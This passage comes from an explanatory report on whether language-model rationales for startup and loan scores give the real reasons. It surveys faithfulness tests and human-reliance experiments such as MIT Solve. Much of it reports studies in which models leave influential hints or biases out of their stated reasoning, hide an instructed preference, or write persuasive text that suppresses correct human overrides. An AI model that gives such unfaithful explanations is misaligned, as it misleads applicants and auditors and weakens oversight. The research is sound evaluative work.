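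A VC firm or lender with a fixed pass mark could commit more firmly by promising that if founders return within a year with the specified changes, it will score them with the old model or send the application straight to a person. It would occasionally have to review a company that its new model would have filtered out, but an hour of a partner's time is little compared with the year the founders spent following the firm's advice.

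## Written reasons from language models, and tests of whether stated reasons are the real ones

An attribution is a list of numbers, and most investors would rather read a paragraph. A language model can write a paragraph explaining any score, including one that another system produced. Such a *rationale* takes little effort to produce and usually sounds sensible, but the factors it cites may not be the ones that affected the score. Researchers have developed several tests to check whether they are, and nearly all of them change the application and run the model again.

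### Whether the reasons come before or after the score

A language model writes a word or so at a time, and each new word depends on the text before it. Suppose a VC firm's model reads Hollin's pitch deck, writes "55", and then adds a paragraph about the founders' inexperience. The paragraph can't have influenced the 55, because the model had already written the number. Inexperience may well have lowered the score, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the paragraph gives the real reason, and the model could have written an equally fluent justification for a 75.

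If the model writes the paragraph before the score, the paragraph may or may not influence the score. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing out their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. The model can also still use the whole deck when it writes the score, so a famous backer's name can raise the score without appearing in the paragraph.

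Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent this by splitting the assessment into steps. The model first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source. The software locks the notes, the model scores each criterion from the notes alone, and a formula combines the scores. They tested the procedure on 1,000 text summaries, some of which carried misleading labels about who had written them. The labels swayed the model's rankings and explanations markedly less than when it picked a winner and then explained the choice. For a startup, the note-taking would be the weak point, because a model that has seen the famous backer's name may take more generous notes.

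A firm can also use ordinary code to calculate the score from the model's statements, as Sapphire does. *MARS* (2026), which describes a malware scanner built this way, notes that the calculation is then repeatable, but that this does not show the statements were correct.

### Arguments for and against a startup

In *DIALECTIC* (Bae, Malberg and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the Technical University of Munich and two VC firms describe a system that stages a debate about each startup and calculates the startup's score from the arguments. The system starts with one question each about the company in general, its team, its product and its market. A language model breaks each question into smaller ones suited to the industry and answers them from company data and web searches. It then writes five arguments for investing and five against, and records which answers each argument uses.

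Next, the model plays several roles in turn. As a critic, it attacks each argument. As a judge, it rates the argument on 14 criteria from 1 to 7, so the most an argument can earn is 98. It then rewrites the argument to improve the ratings. After two rounds, the software keeps the four best arguments on each side and calculates:

decision score = total ratings of arguments for − total ratings of arguments against + τ

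The firm sets τ to make the system more lenient or more strict, and the system recommends investing if the decision score is above zero. Suppose τ is zero and Hollin's four best arguments for investing score 80, 76, 74 and 70, a total of 300. The four against score 82, 79, 77 and 74, a total of 312. Hollin's decision score is therefore −12, so the system recommends against investing.

Unlike an explanation written after a score, the arguments determine this result, but they do so through their quality as arguments. The 14 criteria cover whether the premises are believable and relevant, but also whether the argument makes its author seem credible, stirs emotions that make investors more receptive, and persuades. If the model had written a clumsier version of the strongest argument against Hollin and earned 69 instead of 82, Hollin would have scored +1 and passed, although nothing about the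 company had changed. "The founders are inexperienced" is therefore only part of the reason for the refusal, and the rest is how well the model argued the point.

The instructions also tell the model that a lack of data is not a good argument against a company. The system may therefore have less to use against a startup that leaves its revenue out of its deck than against one that reports a disappointing figure.

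Bae and colleagues tested the system on 259 European startups that five VC funds had put on their watchlists in 2021. They counted a startup as successful if it had raised a Series A round (usually the first large round after seed funding) or a later one by September 2025, and 25% of them had. They used half the startups to choose the settings and the other half for the final test. Among the startups used to choose the settings, the arguments' ratings kept rising with each round of rewriting, but the predictions improved only up to the second round and then got worse.

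In the final test, Bae and colleagues found that the system's precision was comparable to that of the human investors. That comparison is very weak, because the funds had backed only six of the 259 companies, and two of those six succeeded. The area under the precision-recall curve is a broader measure that summarises precision over every possible pass mark. The system scored 0.242, which is no better than the score of about 0.25 expected from ranking the startups at random. Bae and colleagues did not test whether the facts in the winning arguments had affected the score.

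### Checking the sources and checking the reasons

Sapphire's analysts checked whether sources supported the claims that Tang and Carson gave them, and found full support for 84%. They could do this without access to the model, but checking faithfulness, or whether the stated reasons are the real ones, usually means rerunning the model on an altered application.

A statement can pass either check and fail the other, as in this invented rationale for Hollin's low score:

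| Statement in the rationale | Do the sources back it? | Did it lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither founder has sold a company | Yes | Yes |
| Farmers are slow to adopt new equipment | Yes, an industry report | No |
| The deck names no paying customers | No, it names three in small type | Yes, the model missed them |
| The company has no patent | No, it has one | No |

Hollin's founders most need to see the statement about customers, because it reveals a mistake that lowered their score. A firm that deleted every unsupported statement before sending out its rationales would delete this one too. The rationale would then describe Hollin more accurately but leave out a reason for its score.

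Mistakes of this sort seem to be common, at least in small models. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave open models general-knowledge questions, each with several possible answers and a short profile of each answer. The models had to choose one answer, name a rival they had ruled out, and state what its profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile contained the fact the model had called missing.

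Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked the model again, then compared the result with adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile. In one of three sets of tests, the missing fact changed the model's decision in the profile's favour more often than the irrelevant sentence did (an odds ratio of 3.6, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 8.3). The other two sets showed no clear difference. The irrelevant sentence also had more effect in the profile that the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned. An investor who adds "three paying customers" to Hollin's deck and sees the score rise should therefore also test the deck with an irrelevant sentence instead, to see whether the score rises as much.

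### Taking the stated reasons out

The best-known measures of faithfulness come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a set of tests for models that highlight the passages behind their answers. Let x be the application, r the parts of it that the explanation names, and m the model's score:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes the named parts, so a high value means they mattered. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those parts, so a low value means they were almost enough on their own to produce the score. DeYoung and colleagues applied these measures to the probability a model gives its chosen answer, but they also work for a startup's score.

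Suppose Aldercote scores 80, and the stated reasons are its signed customers and its founder's experience. The deck scores 52 without the passages about them and 74 with only those passages. Comprehensiveness is therefore 28 (80 − 52) and sufficiency is 6 (80 − 74), which supports the rationale. If the deck had scored 77 without the passages and 50 with only them, the values would have been 3 and 30, and something missing from the rationale would have accounted for most of the 80.

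Removing the real cause of Hollin's low score should raise the score. But if the tester deletes everything about the founders, the model will be scoring a company with no founders, and may give it an even lower score. The tester has to substitute ordinary founders, which means choosing a baseline, as with an attribution. Also, if Aldercote's customers appear on two slides and the tester deletes only one, the score may not change even though the customers mattered.

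Some researchers compare a model's stated reasons for a score with an attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to that score. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) checks the model's reasons against SHAP values, and *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) makes the same comparison on bankruptcies, loan repayments and expired licences. A mismatch is a good reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the stated reasons are wrong, because the SHAP values would also change with a different baseline.

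*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls a rationale unsound if it names factors that had no effect, and incomplete if it leaves out factors that had one. It gives an example of incompleteness from earlier research, in which GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job. The model preferred the woman, and still preferred the woman after the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes, but its explanations never gave sex as a reason in 100 trials of each version.

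Luo and colleagues propose changing the score to fit the explanation. A second model lists the facts in the application that the explanation did not give as reasons and deletes them, and the first model then scores what is left. They tested this on questions with a planted hint, measuring the correlation between each factor's effect on the answer and how often the explanation gave it as a reason. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

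A VC firm could use the method to ensure that a famous backer affects a startup's score only if the rationale mentions the backer. But the method would also delete any mention of a patent that the first rationale left out for lack of space, and the startup could lose points as a result.

### Adding something that should not matter

Testers can also add a cue that should be irrelevant, see whether the answer changes, and then look for the cue in the explanation. Miles Turpin and colleagues started this line of research in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they put biasing features such as suggested answers into prompts. The features changed the models' answers but went unmentioned in their written reasoning.

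In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a study of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so investors have no reason to trust an explanation more because it is long.

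Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download. The models mentioned between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers. They mentioned only 53.9% of such hints when these appealed to the user's opinion, much like a partner's note that reads "I like this one". A keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are normally all that founders and investors see. These percentages are rough, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

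Scoring a pitch is more like judging an essay than answering a multiple-choice question. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as the year of writing, and then swapped the labels. The shift below is how much more often a model chose the first text when its label changed from 1950 to 2025.

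| Model | Factual answers: shift | Reasons mentioning the date | Creative writing: shift | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when they judged factual answers, but it still influenced their judgments at least as much as it influenced GPT-4o's. The models also preferred texts labelled as an expert's work, but almost never gave the label as a reason. All six models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be harder to influence.

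Luo and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, telling the model to ignore the cue, on their hint questions. This brought the explanations closer to the real causes overall, but when a hint still changed the answer, the models hardly ever mentioned it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rate of mentioning it fell from 0.225 to 0.019 for one model and from 0.12 to zero for the other. A firm that writes "ignore the names of existing investors" in its instructions may reduce the names' influence but make any remaining influence harder to spot.

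Researchers disagree about whether leaving out a cue makes an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One possible defense is that no short explanation can list every influence, and the factors it does list may all have mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is stricter and requires a faithful explanation to be complete as well. In investment, the answer should depend on what is missing. Few people would mind if a rationale left out a slight preference for short decks, but a founder who lost points because her backer was little known could fairly complain if the rationale didn't mention it.

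Each test with a planted cue also covers only the cue that the tester thought of, and models can give unfaithful reasons even when no cue is planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which models could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

### An audit with swapped investors

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the names of a startup's existing investors affect the scores a firm's model gives. She takes 100 pitches and makes two versions of each, identical except that one names a famous investor and the other an obscure one. The model scores all 200 versions and writes a rationale for each.

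| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions get the same score | 82 |
| The scores differ and a rationale mentions the investor | 3 |
| The scores differ and neither rationale mentions the investor | 15 |

She can't yet attribute the 18 differences to the investor's name, because a model may score the same pitch differently on two runs. So she has the model score each unchanged pitch again. If 17 of the 100 scores change, she has almost no evidence that the name matters. If only 4 change, about 14 of the 18 differences probably come from the name.

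The direction of the changes is also evidence. Random variation should raise the score for each name about equally often. If the famous investor's version scored higher in 16 of the 18 pairs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 760 audits. A split of nine and nine would fit random variation, but the famous name could also have helped some startups and hurt others.

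Suppose the auditor finds 4 changes on the repeat run and a split of 16 to 2. She can conclude that the name affects scores and that the rationales usually leave it out, since they mentioned it in 3 of roughly 14 cases (21%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 48%, so she should not use this audit to rank the firm's model against another.

The audit does not show that the firm should remove investors' names, because a well-known investor may have examined the company carefully, which would make its decision to invest real evidence. The audit also does not show that the other reasons in the rationales are false, since strong sales could have raised a score as well. The 82 unchanged pairs do not establish that their rationales give the real reasons, because the founders' university might have influenced the scores in every pair, and the auditor did not vary it.

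The auditor also can't identify which of the 18 changes were random, so she can't tell a particular founder whether the name affected the founder's score. To find out, she would have to run the pitch many times with each name and compare the average scores.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran an audit like this on lending decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven models approve or reject up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another model suggested attributes that might matter and wrote paired versions of each application. An attribute counted as a hidden influence if decisions flipped significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the deciding model cited the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

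Five of the seven models approved women more often than men with the same application, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These effects are small, and details of the altered applications may explain some of them. But neither gender nor tone appeared regularly in the reasons the models gave.

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version on the grounds of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A reader checking sources would have accepted both rationales, because the ratio was in the application and the figure was correct. An applicant sees only her own decision, so she can't make the comparison needed to reveal the real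 difference.

### Predicting the next score

An explanation that identifies what matters to a model should help a reader predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test. A reader sees a case and the model's answer, and then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different case. The reader does this once without the explanation and once with it:

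gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an investor predicts 60% of Hollin's altered results correctly without the rationale and 70% with it, the gain is 25%, which is the share of the investor's errors that the rationale removed (0.10 ÷ 0.40).

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, asking, for example, whether an employee would leave or a bank customer would accept an offer. Five models, including some of the 18, read the explanations. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. This is the best evidence that models' explanations of their own answers contain real information.

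Most of the gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanation and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the help therefore came from a sensible account of the case, which any capable model could have written, and about four points came from knowledge that only the model itself had.

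In about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. Random variation accounts for some of the errors, since nobody can fully predict a model whose answers vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-32B and found that a perfect reader could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

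Averages can also hide the cases that matter most to an auditor. When Luo and colleagues used the same measure on questions where a planted hint had swayed the model, the gain was negative for both models they tested, meaning that readers did better without the explanation.

### Models and decisions with a known rule

All these tests infer a model's reasons from its behaviour, and they don't always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they rely on different assumptions and that their results vary by task and model. Researchers can check a test by using it on a model whose true reasons they already know.

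Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to favour certain loan applicants. They told it to hide the preference in half of the 80 trials and to state it openly in the other half. The method caught 85% of the hidden preferences and never mistook an open one for a hidden one. An auditor who uses it and finds nothing could still have missed a hidden influence, especially one nobody thought to test for.

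Sometimes a fixed rule determines the decision and a language model only explains it, as might happen when a funder screens grant applications for eligibility. A tester can then compare every explanation with the rule. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, collected 141,750 explanations that 20 models gave for refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, student aid and public housing.

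In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation was accurate and cited the right regulation, but it mentioned only the assets. A family that reduced its assets and applied again would have been refused because of the home. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37% would have left the applicant facing another refusal after fixing every problem mentioned.

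The best current models did much better. Those from Anthropic and OpenAI named enough facts to change the outcome in 92 to 99% of refusals with several reasons, although some still struggled when four or more reasons applied. Asking for every reason, rather than a two-to-four-sentence explanation, also helped the weaker models. A funder can catch the remaining errors by asking whether acting on the explanation would work. A strong AI judge noticed the problem when Arunkumar asked this, but AI judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct.

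Models also give poor advice about what would change their decisions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when leading models were asked what change would have reversed an answer, the changes they suggested nearly always worked but were usually far larger than necessary. A model might tell Hollin to find 40 more customers when four would be enough. A firm that can rerun its model should search for the smallest change itself instead of asking the model for it.

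### Using a rationale that may not be faithful

Investors can reply that they don't much care what affected the score. If they learn from a rationale that a competitor has just raised $20 million, that is useful as long as it's true, even if the competitor had no effect on the model. Human analysts' memos are often written after the decision too, and partners still find them worth reading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether models explain their own answers faithfully and whether existing tests suit such explanations. This gives investors another reason to judge a rationale by its contents.

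The reply works when the investor treats the rationale as research and makes up her own mind. She needs claims she can check, such as "the competitor raised $20 million in March" rather than "the team lacks hunger", and enough time to check them. She also needs some assurance that the rationale hasn't left out opposing facts, since a list of true statements can still be one-sided. A system that argues both for and against a company, like the one built by Bae and colleagues, has an advantage here regardless of the quality of its scores.

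It stops working once she lets the score influence her decision. Suppose she checks five claims about Hollin, finds them all true, and becomes more confident in the score of 55. She has learned about Hollin, but not whether the score came from Hollin's sales or from its backer's name. The reply doesn't help a founder who wants to know why they were turned down, or a US lender, which must give the factors it actually used. People can also make a system's explanations misleading on purpose, so an auditor who suspects discrimination can't rely on them, even if all their claims are true.

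## What explanations do to investors' and screeners' decisions

In a field experiment on proposals for new health ventures, screeners who read the software's written reasons caught fewer of its mistaken rejections than screeners who saw only its verdict. This is surprising, because reasons give a screener or investor something to check when deciding whether to ignore a score.

### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

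*Trust* is an investor's belief that the software gives good recommendations, and *reliance* is how often she follows them. An investor with 200 pitch decks to read by Friday may rely on software she distrusts. *Calibrated reliance* means following the software when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Suppose an investor screens 100 companies with software that is right about 70 of them. At first she sees only "pass" or "reject". Then her firm adds rationales, which she finds reassuring, and she screens another 100 companies of the same kind:

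| What she sees | 70 right recommendations | 30 wrong recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Follows 56 | Follows 9, overrides 21 | 56 + 21 = 77 |
| Recommendation and rationale | Follows 63 | Follows 21, overrides 9 | 63 + 9 = 72 |

She now agrees with the software 84 times instead of 65, and would probably tell a survey that the rationales helped. But she gained only seven correct decisions by following more good advice, and lost twelve by following more bad advice. As a formula:

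change in accuracy = p × a − (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the rise in how often she follows the right ones, and b is the rise in how often she follows the wrong ones. In the example, 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 gives a loss of 5 percentage points. If the software were right 95% of the time, the same change in her behaviour would give a gain of 7.5 points. Whether extra reliance helps therefore depends on the software's accuracy, which investors seldom know.

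### The experiment at MIT Solve

MIT Solve runs annual competitions for ventures with a social purpose, with up to $1 million in funding, and receives more applications than it can easily read. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, worked with its directors to test whether AI could help with the first round of screening. They had 228 people screen 48 real applications to the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, sponsors or reviewers) and 156 volunteers from its wider community. Each used a standard rubric to decide whether an application was good enough for the next round. Together they made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

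OpenAI's GPT-4 model recommended passing or failing each application and named the criteria behind each failure. The screeners worked under three conditions:

- no AI help
- a *black-box recommendation*, which gave the verdict without a rationale
- the same recommendation with a rationale, which the researchers call "narrative AI"

Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions and chose the applications at random. Differences between the conditions should therefore come from what the screeners saw, not who they were. GPT-4's rationales may not have been the real reasons for its verdicts.

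Screeners who saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application than screeners without AI. Adding a rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 failed an application on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. But when it used subjective criteria, which call for opinion, screeners followed its recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they had a rationale.

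The criterion might matter because some reasons are easier to check than others. If the stated reason is that an application describes no working prototype, the screener can look for one. But if the reason is that the idea isn't original enough, nothing in the application will settle the question, and a confident paragraph from GPT-4 may be the most definite opinion available. The pattern was the same for experts and volunteers, so expertise didn't protect screeners against this.

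Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks to gauge how closely screeners engaged with the recommendations. On objective failures, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override GPT-4, especially when they had a rationale. On subjective failures, those who clicked more tended to agree with it, especially when they had no rationale. This fits the idea that closer examination helps only if there is something to find. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to click more, and screeners who already doubted a recommendation may have clicked more to look for reasons to reject it.

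### How the findings changed between versions

Lane and colleagues have revised the paper several times. The experiment stayed the same, but their conclusions about the quality of the decisions changed.

| Version | Whether screeners followed the AI | Whether they decided better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Rationales raised agreement by 12 points on subjective criteria | Not among the main findings |
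| 2025 | Screeners with AI agreed with it more, especially on rejections | Both AI conditions beat unaided screening; rationales added nothing |
| 2026 | Rationales raised agreement with rejections in particular | Black-box recommendations improved decisions; recommendations with rationales did not |

The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, links the extra agreement to how persuasive a rationale was and how consistent it was across criteria. It also warns that rationales may lead screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential. The newest version, as described by the trade journalist Heather Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, concludes that rationales suppress "productive overrides" (correct decisions to depart from the AI) by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

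In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reports how often screeners overrode GPT-4 when it recommended rejecting a proposal that experts rated highly. They did so 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, but 40% of the time if they also saw a rationale. The rationale therefore led to about four more mistaken rejections for every ten decisions on such proposals. The experiment used only 48 proposals, so these percentages probably depend on a few of them.

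The software consultancy Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports from the newest version of the MIT Solve study that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time, both when they saw its rationales and when they saw only its recommendations. Unaided screeners reached the same verdict as GPT-4 54% of the time. MIT Solve could easily have missed the problem with showing rationales if it had tracked only the overall rate of agreement.

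In all the versions, rationales make people follow the AI more in some cases. In the two later versions, people make no better decisions with rationales than with a recommendation alone. The versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI at all. Because they all use the same experiment, the difference must come from how the researchers measured or analysed quality, so the question remains open.

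The experiment judged the quality of decisions by their agreement with a panel of four human experts, according to Okoone, so a mistaken rejection is one that the panel would not have made. This measure doesn't show which ventures went on to improve anyone's health. The experts may also share some of GPT-4's biases, such as a bias toward well-written applications. If so, screeners who followed GPT-4 would look better than they were, and the experiment would overstate the benefit of black-box recommendations.

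A shared preference is less likely to explain the result on rationales. If it did, the screeners who followed GPT-4 most would have done better, but those who read rationales followed more of its rejections without doing better. The result also comes from one model, now old, and one round of one competition. A newer model might make fewer mistaken rejections, and by the formula above, rationales would then do less harm even if screeners trusted them just as much.

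### An experiment whose authors weakened their claim

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers, so it didn't need a panel. The researchers ran three studies with university students in science and engineering and paid them for each correct answer.

In one experiment, 27 students answered visual puzzles three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a SmarterArticles commentary on the research, reports that their accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they read the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they read the explanation.

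The second study divided 100 students into five groups, four of which had some form of AI help. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Two of the groups differed most in how they handled its mistakes:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| The AI's probability for each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |

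The students with explanations scored 8.4 points higher than the students who saw probabilities on the six puzzles the AI got right, which added 5.0 points (0.6 × 8.4) to their overall accuracy. But they scored 21.3 points lower on the other four, which subtracted 8.5 points (0.4 × 21.3). Overall, they were 3.5 points less accurate.

The paper's first version, *The Persuasion Paradox* (April 2026), stated in its abstract that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". According to SmarterArticles, the researchers posted a revision in August with a new title and removed the word "persuasion" from the text. In the revision, the differences in how well the groups recovered from the AI's mistakes were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). If all four kinds of help worked equally well, differences that large would still appear about one time in eighteen.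 With only 20 students in each group, the puzzle results suggest, but don't prove, that explanations hide mistakes.

The third study gives a better reason for caution, because it points the other way. Eighty students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was again right six times in ten:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|
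| Nothing more | 48.5% |
| A stated probability | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

Only the last group did better than the AI would have done alone. It also recovered best from the AI's mistakes, at 47.5% compared with 35.0% for the group that saw probabilities. The comparison with human experts is evidence against the theory that reasons mislead people because a machine wrote them. It doesn't show that language models explain better than experts in general, since the researchers adapted the expert explanations from earlier work.

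### Reasons that a reader can check

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the opposite results may have arisen because explanations are easier to check for logic questions than for visual puzzles. A logic question and its explanation are both in words, so if the explanation says that an argument mistakes correlation for cause, the student can reread the passage and see whether it does. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues can't confirm this reason, because the studies also differed in the model, the explanations and how informative the probabilities were.

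In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles, they found that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain. How much people over-relied on the AI varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely enable people and AI to do better together than either would alone, and that an explanation is useful when it lets the reader verify the answer.

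The MIT Solve results fit this pattern. Rationales swayed screeners on subjective criteria, where the screeners had little to check, but made no significant difference on objective ones.

A startup rationale is harder to check than an explanation of a logic question, even when it contains only facts. A student who confirms that an argument confuses correlation with cause has her answer, but an investor who confirms that neither of Hollin's founders has sold a company still doesn't know whether that is a good reason to reject Hollin. The LSAT result is therefore probably close to the best an investor could hope for.

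People may also fail to check information in front of them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of people who planned nurses' shifts with AI advice. They welcomed the explanations, and several said these made them more willing to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. They looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which suggests that they read the explanation instead of checking the plan.

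In some fields, expertise seems to help people resist being swayed by AI explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on research in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations swayed members of the public who judged medical images, while primary care physicians were more resistant. The experts at MIT Solve were no more resistant than the volunteers. One possible reason is that physicians learn from cases with known diagnoses, whereas Lane and colleagues defined expertise by a person's connection to MIT Solve. Experienced venture investors may be more like the MIT Solve experts, because they rarely find out whether a company they rejected would have succeeded.

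### Experiments with investments and loans

Explanations can also change what investors believe about the world. In *Expl(AI)ned* (2023), Kevin Bauer, Moritz von Zahn and Oliver Hinz had laypeople play an investment game and property professionals estimate the prices of German apartments. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw attributions, which show how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. The attributions changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information, and the change carried over to related decisions. But people adjusted their beliefs more readily when an attribution confirmed what they already thought, so misconceptions could persist and build up.

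An investor who believes that first-time founders usually fail would take Hollin's low team rating as further proof. If the software had learned from her firm's past choices to rate such founders low, she would be mistaking her own opinion for independent evidence. An attribution can reinforce her belief in this way even if it is perfectly faithful to how the software produced the rating.

Explanations can also help companies sell financial advice. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Daniel Ben David, Yehezkel Resheff and Talia Tron (2021) had people play an online game with real money and choose whether to take an adviser's suggestions. Explanations based on the model's accuracy led more people to adopt its advice early on. Detailed explanations kept more people using the model after it made a mistake, and people were willing to pay more for AI advice that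 came with an explanation.

Those results are good for the seller but may not be for the investor. An explanation that keeps her using a model after a mistake helps her if the model is sound and the mistake was bad luck, but if the mistake showed that the model was poor, it keeps her relying on a bad one. Adoption is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

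In an experiment by Alex Chan, *Preference for Explanations* (2025), people who allocated loans with the help of AI tended to avoid explanations or undervalue them, according to the D^3 Institute at Harvard. A loan officer whose pay depends on profit might not want to learn that a profitable model relies on something she would have to object to. A lender that offers its staff explanations should therefore check whether anyone opens them.

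### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The simplest way to preserve an investor's own judgment is to ask for it first. She would rate Hollin's team before learning that the software gave it a 4. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) recommends adding steps like this because a strong AI can discourage people from thinking for themselves. It also suggests that the AI withhold its advice when a case is too likely to be an exception to its usual patterns.

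In the first puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, every student answered alone before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, students switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time if they had the lowest confidence in their own, but only 35.9% of the time if they had the highest. Confidence helped students resist bad advice when their first answer was right, but it also kept them from correcting mistakes when the AI was right. Because no student saw the AI's answer first, the study can't show whether deciding alone first leads to better results.

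*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks take up scarce time, can become a formality, and can make people hold more firmly to a mistaken first view. A busy VC firm could not ask a partner to rate every lead unaided, but it could ask for this on companies near its pass mark, where a second opinion is most likely to change the result.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

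Another design leaves out the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that the software should provide evidence for and against each option and let the person decide. For Hollin, the investor would see the patent and the pilot farms as evidence for investing, and the founders' inexperience and the nine farms that don't pay as evidence against. She would not see the score of 55, which might sway her towards a rejection.

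*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a version of this on house prices. People used the evidence more often when they could examine it for each possible price band than when they received a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. But when the evidence was misleading, many followed it to the wrong answer. Some people who received a recommendation noticed such errors. One overruled the model because it had overlooked that the house was very old.

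The software still influences decisions when its verdict is removed, because it selects and weighs the evidence. If it missed Hollin's three paying customers, the case for investing would omit them. Lane and colleagues suggest that future systems show reasons on both sides and openly invite screeners to disagree, but according to Okoone these are proposals for later research. An experiment could hide the final score of Bae and colleagues' debate system from some investors and compare their decisions with those of investors who see it.

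### Showing a probability

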